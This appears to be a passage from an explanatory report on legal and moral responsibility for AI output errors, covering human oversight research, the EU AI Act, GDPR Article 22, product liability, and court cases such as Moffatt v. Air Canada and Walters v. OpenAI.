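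If no one can fix the model and checking its output properly takes more time than the AI saves, it is more efficient to restrict its use. Suppose AI saves an officer 12 minutes on a report, but checking the draft against the footage takes 20. The officer would finish sooner by writing the report unaided.

It is unclear how much time Draft One saves. Departments that use it say it frees up 30% to 40% of an officer's time, according to the Denver newspaper Westword (2025). But Stanley cites a randomised trial in one department in which officers with the tool wrote reports no faster than those without it. If the trial is representative, even a short additional check would make reports take longer with the tool than without it.

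Axon's default settings restrict Draft One to incidents without arrests or felonies, which limits the damage from a missed error. But its executives have said that police departments and prosecutors are rapidly turning these restrictions off. The prosecutor's office in King County, which includes Seattle, has decided for now not to accept police narratives written with AI.

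## Who is responsible when the user could have corrected the output

A police officer who signs a report written with Draft One, Axon's AI report-writing tool, vouches for its accuracy. If the report contains an admission that the suspect never made, the error might have been prevented by the officer who approved the report, the police department that chose the tool, or Axon, which built it. The officer's ability to correct the report therefore does not settle who should answer for the error.

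### The case for holding the user responsible

The user is the last person who could have stopped the harm, and often the only one who knows what the output is for. Holding users responsible also gives them a reason to check the output. If lawyers could blame ChatGPT for invented citations, they would have less reason to look them up, and their clients would bear more of the loss.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, describe the argument that the law needs a person who can be held liable, because an AI system can't compensate a victim and isn't deterred by the threat of having to pay. Their example is a doctor who reviews and confirms an AI's diagnosis. The argument shows that somebody must be liable, but it doesn't have to be the doctor, because the hospital and the developer can also pay and change what they do.

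One way to assign responsibility between the user and the developer is to ask who could have prevented the harm most easily. A lawyer can look up a case cited in the output in minutes. Almost no single user can detect a bias that shows only across hundreds of outputs, but a developer can measure it.

### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents with automated systems and how the media covered them. She uses "moral crumple zone" to describe blaming someone who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that in a moral crumple zone the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

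In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. Prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge Uber. She was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been streaming a television show on her phone. But Uber had given her a job that few people can do well, because it required constant attention while giving her almost nothing to do.

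*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes a similar case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers who had used it. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though by the chief's own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not decided to give detectives such an unreliable tool.

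Green reviewed 41 policies on government algorithms from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all three approaches share two flaws. First, they offer weak protection, because most evidence suggests that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the promise of human oversight makes flawed systems look safe to adopt and shifts blame from the leaders who chose them to the staff who use them. Agencies and vendors can credit the algorithm when things go well and blame the operator when they go badly.

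Green's clearest example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court relied on judges' discretion and required a list of warnings about the tool. It then upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the score is useless unless it is allowed to change sentences, and if it is allowed to, it has to be good enough to do so.

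Much of Green's evidence concerns risk scores, which are harder to check than a draft letter about something the writer knows well. He also acknowledges that the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores. The first flaw he identifies therefore varies in severity between tasks. The second remains even when people review well, because a good reviewer can still be blamed for someone else's decision to buy a bad system. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) likewise warns organisations against using a human reviewer to deflect accountability.

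### What a person needs in order to be responsible

A middle position is that users are responsible when they had a real chance to prevent the harm. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to judge this. They argue that someone overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if that person meets four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can change the system or its effects. A stop button that does nothing is not enough.
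- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it out, which someone exhausted or numbed by boredom may be unable to do.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

When a charity worker's chatbot puts the wrong appeal deadline in a draft of a tenant's letter, the worker has causal power because the date is easy to change. The worker probably wants the tenant to have the right date. Whether the worker has self-control depends on their workload. Epistemic access is the condition most in doubt, since the worker must either know the deadline or have a reason to look it up.

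Most users of writing assistants have nearly complete power over the draft but may not know what is wrong with it. Users of AI agents can also lack the power to change the outcome, if the agent has already sent the message. No user has much power over the model itself.

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions are enough for moral responsibility. They summarise their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". This separates whether a user is responsible from whether the user is an effective safeguard, two questions that the makers conflate in their argument. People who asked Grok to undress women in photos knew what they were doing and could have stopped, so they were fully responsible, but they were no safeguard. A careful layperson with no way to recognise a false legal claim is neither responsible nor an effective safeguard.

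Ignorance does not always excuse the user. A lawyer who files an invented case may not know it is invented, but usually knows that chatbots invent cases and that a database search would show whether this one exists. The lawyer is responsible for the earlier decision not to check. A woman who translates her CV into a language she can't read has no equally easy way to check the translation.

Employers can also weaken oversight without removing anyone's authority. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must both hire the best candidates and correct unfairness in the AI's recommendations. If the only remedy is to invite candidates who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. Accountability measures can also backfire, because staff who must write a report each time they overrule the system, but not when they agree with it, may let a doubtful output through.

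More than one person can be responsible. If an employer and a reviewer both meet the conditions, Sterz and colleagues regard both as responsible. They warn that their account is not a blueprint for legal liability, which differs between countries and fields of law. They also leave open how much knowledge or power is enough, and many real disputes depend on that.

### Design first, then guards, then warnings

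Safety engineers usually try first to remove a hazard by design, then guard against whatever remains, and finally warn users about what the guards cannot stop. A paper shredder can have a slot too narrow for fingers, a sensor that stops the motor if something thick enters, and a sticker showing a crossed-out hand. The slot protects a toddler who cannot read, while the sticker works only if people notice it and obey it every time.

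The developer of an AI tool that summarises CVs could first train the model until it rarely omits qualifications, then add software that compares each summary with the CV and holds back those with gaps. The developer would tell recruiters to check for omissions only after taking both steps. Terms of use that leave all checking to the user reverse this order, unless the developer has already taken those steps.

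The EU's AI Act follows the engineers' order for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". It must then control the risks it cannot eliminate, and give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. Any remaining risk must be "acceptable". This is the third standard for adequacy set out earlier, a fixed level of safety, though the Act does not specify a number.

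The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires human oversight, particularly for risks that persist despite the other measures. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

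The Act sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their bodies or faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for police and border control. A similar rule might have helped in Detroit, provided the second person didn't repeat the first one's mistake.

The Act also places duties on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's copy of *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and alert the provider.

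Together, these articles cover most of what Sterz and colleagues ask for. The power to reverse an output or stop the system gives overseers causal power, and training gives them epistemic access. Little in the Act corresponds to their requirement of fitting intentions, although its penalties encourage compliance. Sterz and colleagues also criticise Article 14 for mixing a concrete stop button with vague demands for understanding, and for overlooking that people may need to understand a system's input as well as its output. Corrêa and colleagues add that the Act does not address how long oversight should last.

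Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. The requirement is weak if it only makes people aware of the bias. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment, telling professionals that an AI discriminated did not make them rely on it less. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A deployer that gives its staff 96 seconds for each case may cause more over-reliance than any screen layout.

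### Which tools these duties cover, and when

The duties in Articles 9, 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a vehicle, or because its intended purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes employment decisions and credit scoring. A system on that list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence a decision.

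Having a human make the final choice might not qualify a company for this exception. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines state that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's intended purpose. On this reading, a provider of CV-ranking software cannot avoid the duties by calling its rankings suggestions.

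Most everyday generative tools fall outside these duties. An assistant that drafts blog posts, a picture generator and a coding tool are not high-risk merely because their output can be false or biased. People who use AI privately have no deployer duties either, because the definition of a deployer, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces it, excludes "personal non-professional activity". Some other parts of the Act apply to generative tools, including the ban on "nudification" systems.

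General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because the same product can write a poem or rank job applicants. Under the draft guidelines, a provider that markets its system for many purposes may have to treat it as high-risk unless it clearly and consistently rules out high-risk uses. DLA Piper (2026) notes that a clause in the terms of service may not be enough, especially if the provider's advertising mentions recruitment. If the final guidelines keep this rule, a company could not easily sell an assistant to HR departments and then blame recruiters for using it to assess people.

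None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the rules for Annex III uses such as hiring and credit will apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products will follow on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's research service attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

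### Decisions that are human only in form

European data protection law already limits the use of a nominal human decision as an excuse. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

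Because of the word "solely", a lender could try to evade the rule by having an employee click "approve" on each automated refusal and then claiming that a person had decided. Green calls this rubber-stamping. European and British data protection authorities have said that token involvement does not count, and that reviewers need the authority and competence to disagree.

The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that it just supplied scores, while its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had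 found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The Court of Justice was concerned that the applicant would otherwise have no way to get an explanation. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain, because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not have explained a calculation it had never seen. The ruling therefore makes the company that understands the score responsible, even though an employee of another company made the final decision.

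The same reasoning could apply to generative AI. If an employer rejects everyone to whom an AI assistant gives a low rating, Article 22 may still cover the rating even though the employer could formally disagree with it. But courts still have to decide how much reliance is "strong". Testing whether reviewers catch planted errors would give better evidence of their reliance than a high rate of agreement, because careful reviewers would also agree often with an accurate system.

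### Two disputes over false answers

Courts have also had to decide whether people should have doubted a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. It replied that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew, and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

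The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. Liability required that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly gave him false information, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the company was responsible for everything on its website.

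Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer by following the link. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why one part of its website was more trustworthy than another, or why customers should have to check one against the other. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Moffatt could have checked in a minute, but he had no reason to suspect an error, and the company could have prevented the error for every customer at once.

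*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) had the opposite outcome. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covered gun rights, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. It accurately summarised passages he pasted in, but when he supplied a link instead, it first replied that it could not open the link, then produced a false summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money. Riehl soon found that this was untrue and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

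A trial court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact, given ChatGPT's reply about the link, OpenAI's general warnings about errors, and Riehl's own experience of false answers. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or acted with the greater fault that American law requires when a public figure sues, and that he had admitted suffering no actual loss.

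The decisions in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and *Walters v. OpenAI* are compatible. Moffatt believed the chatbot's answer and lost money, while Riehl doubted the answer he got, checked it and harmed nobody. Customers could also expect Air Canada to be right about its own fares, whereas OpenAI offered a general tool with a record of mistakes. Because Riehl's review caught the error, *Walters* does not establish who would have been liable if he had missed it.

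The emphasis on warnings could still cause trouble in later cases. Walters never used ChatGPT or agreed to its terms, and a warning to Riehl could protect Walters only if Riehl heeded it. If a less careful reader had believed the summary and cancelled a contract with Walters, OpenAI could have made the same argument about what a reasonable reader would think. The court would then have had to weigh a standard warning against evidence that many people accept fluent answers without checking them.

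Neither decision binds other courts, and some have since taken a different approach. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction barring xAI from repeating a false statement by Grok about the funding of Campact, a German campaign group. Grok had made the statement publicly on X, so this case too concerned a company's own account. An injunction is also easier to obtain than damages, because it only requires the company to stop.

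### Defective software and the injured person's own fault

The AI Act mostly sets obligations for companies and does not settle who compensates a victim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly answers that question for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by a defective product even if they were not negligent, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

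Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's instructions and warnings, how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and the effects of its ability to keep learning. But according to the directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects caused by their later updates or by their failure to supply updates needed for safety.

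An injured person's own fault can reduce or cancel their compensation. Suppose a defective medical app recommends a dangerous dose and the patient suffers €50,000 of damage. If the patient ignored an obvious sign of the error and a national court put 30% of the blame on them, the manufacturer would owe €35,000. If the patient did nothing wrong but a doctor overlooked the error, the manufacturer would still owe the full €50,000, because a third party's fault does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The manufacturer might be able to recover some of the money from the doctor or the hospital.

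Under this rule, the strong version of the makers' claim fails when someone other than the user is injured. A professional's chance to correct the output may affect how the professional and the manufacturer share the cost, but not what the victim receives. Terms of use that put all risk on the user do not change this, because a manufacturer cannot exclude its liability to an injured person by contract.

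However, the directive lets people claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of private data. They can't use it to claim for discrimination, defamation or a purely financial loss such as Moffatt's. A woman who misses an interview because of a biased summary would have to rely on other laws.

It is also unclear when false text counts as a defect in software. The directive's preamble states that information is not a product. In a 2021 case under the previous directive, the Court of Justice held that wrong advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction. A chatbot's maker could argue that the chatbot's false advice is information too. An injured user could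 answer that the advice results from how the software works, whereas a printed error has nothing to do with the safety of the newspaper as a physical object. National courts will probably have to ask the Court of Justice to decide.

### Testing oversight before relying on it

Legislators could reduce these disputes by finding out in advance whether reviewers can do what the law expects of them. While the AI Act was still a draft, *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) proposed that companies test human oversight for every high-risk use by comparing the results under oversight with what would have happened if nobody had intervened.

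Such a test has to count the good outputs that reviewers spoil as well as the bad ones they fix. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. If reviewers correct 40% of the wrong decisions and overturn 3% of the right ones, they fix 40 and spoil 27, which leaves 13 fewer errors. If c is the share of wrong decisions they correct and o the share of right ones they overturn, review reduces the number of errors only if the AI's error rate is above

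o / (c + o).

In this example, review is worthwhile only if the model's error rate is above about 7%. If a better model gets 20 decisions wrong and the reviewers behave as before, they will fix 8 errors and introduce about 29 new ones, so the company would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed. The threshold falls if a missed error does more harm than a needless correction. If it does ten times as much harm, the threshold is roughly 0.7%. *Keeping an Eye on AI (2026)*, a framework for research on oversight, similarly measures effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and includes the risks that human intervention adds.

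Tests could also show which remedies work. Walter describes an experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more people identify the bias but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback on earlier decisions improved both. A company that only asked its reviewers whether they understood the system would have chosen the explanation.

Green would assume by default that oversight does not work, and would put the burden of proof on the government agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency would test how people use the algorithm in the laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. It would then publish the results and seek approval from the public or an elected body. If it adopted the system, it would keep monitoring how staff used it.

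The final AI Act adopted only part of this idea. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and to ensure the systems meet the Act's other requirements. Since those include effective human oversight, a provider arguably has to test whether people can oversee the system. But the Act does not explicitly require providers to compare the system with and without reviewers, and a provider might try to comply by showing only that the override button works.

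Supporters of testing disagree about what to do after a failed test. Walter would limit or prohibit human oversight where it makes results worse. The Parliament Magazine's article, which calls for randomised trials, proposes keeping a system off the market if it has biases that reviewers cannot correct. Green would have agencies improve the algorithm or stop using it. Removing the reviewers makes sense if the system is safe enough alone and people only add mistakes, but it would leave the harm in place if the system is unsafe without them.

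Accuracy tests also miss some reasons for involving people. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who learns that a failing student is caring for siblings and allows more time for an assignment. A trial that scored the teacher against the AI's marking rules would count the extension as an error. Passing a test does not make an unjust use acceptable either. Green opposes police facial recognition even when it is accurate and well supervised, because he objects to the surveillance itself.
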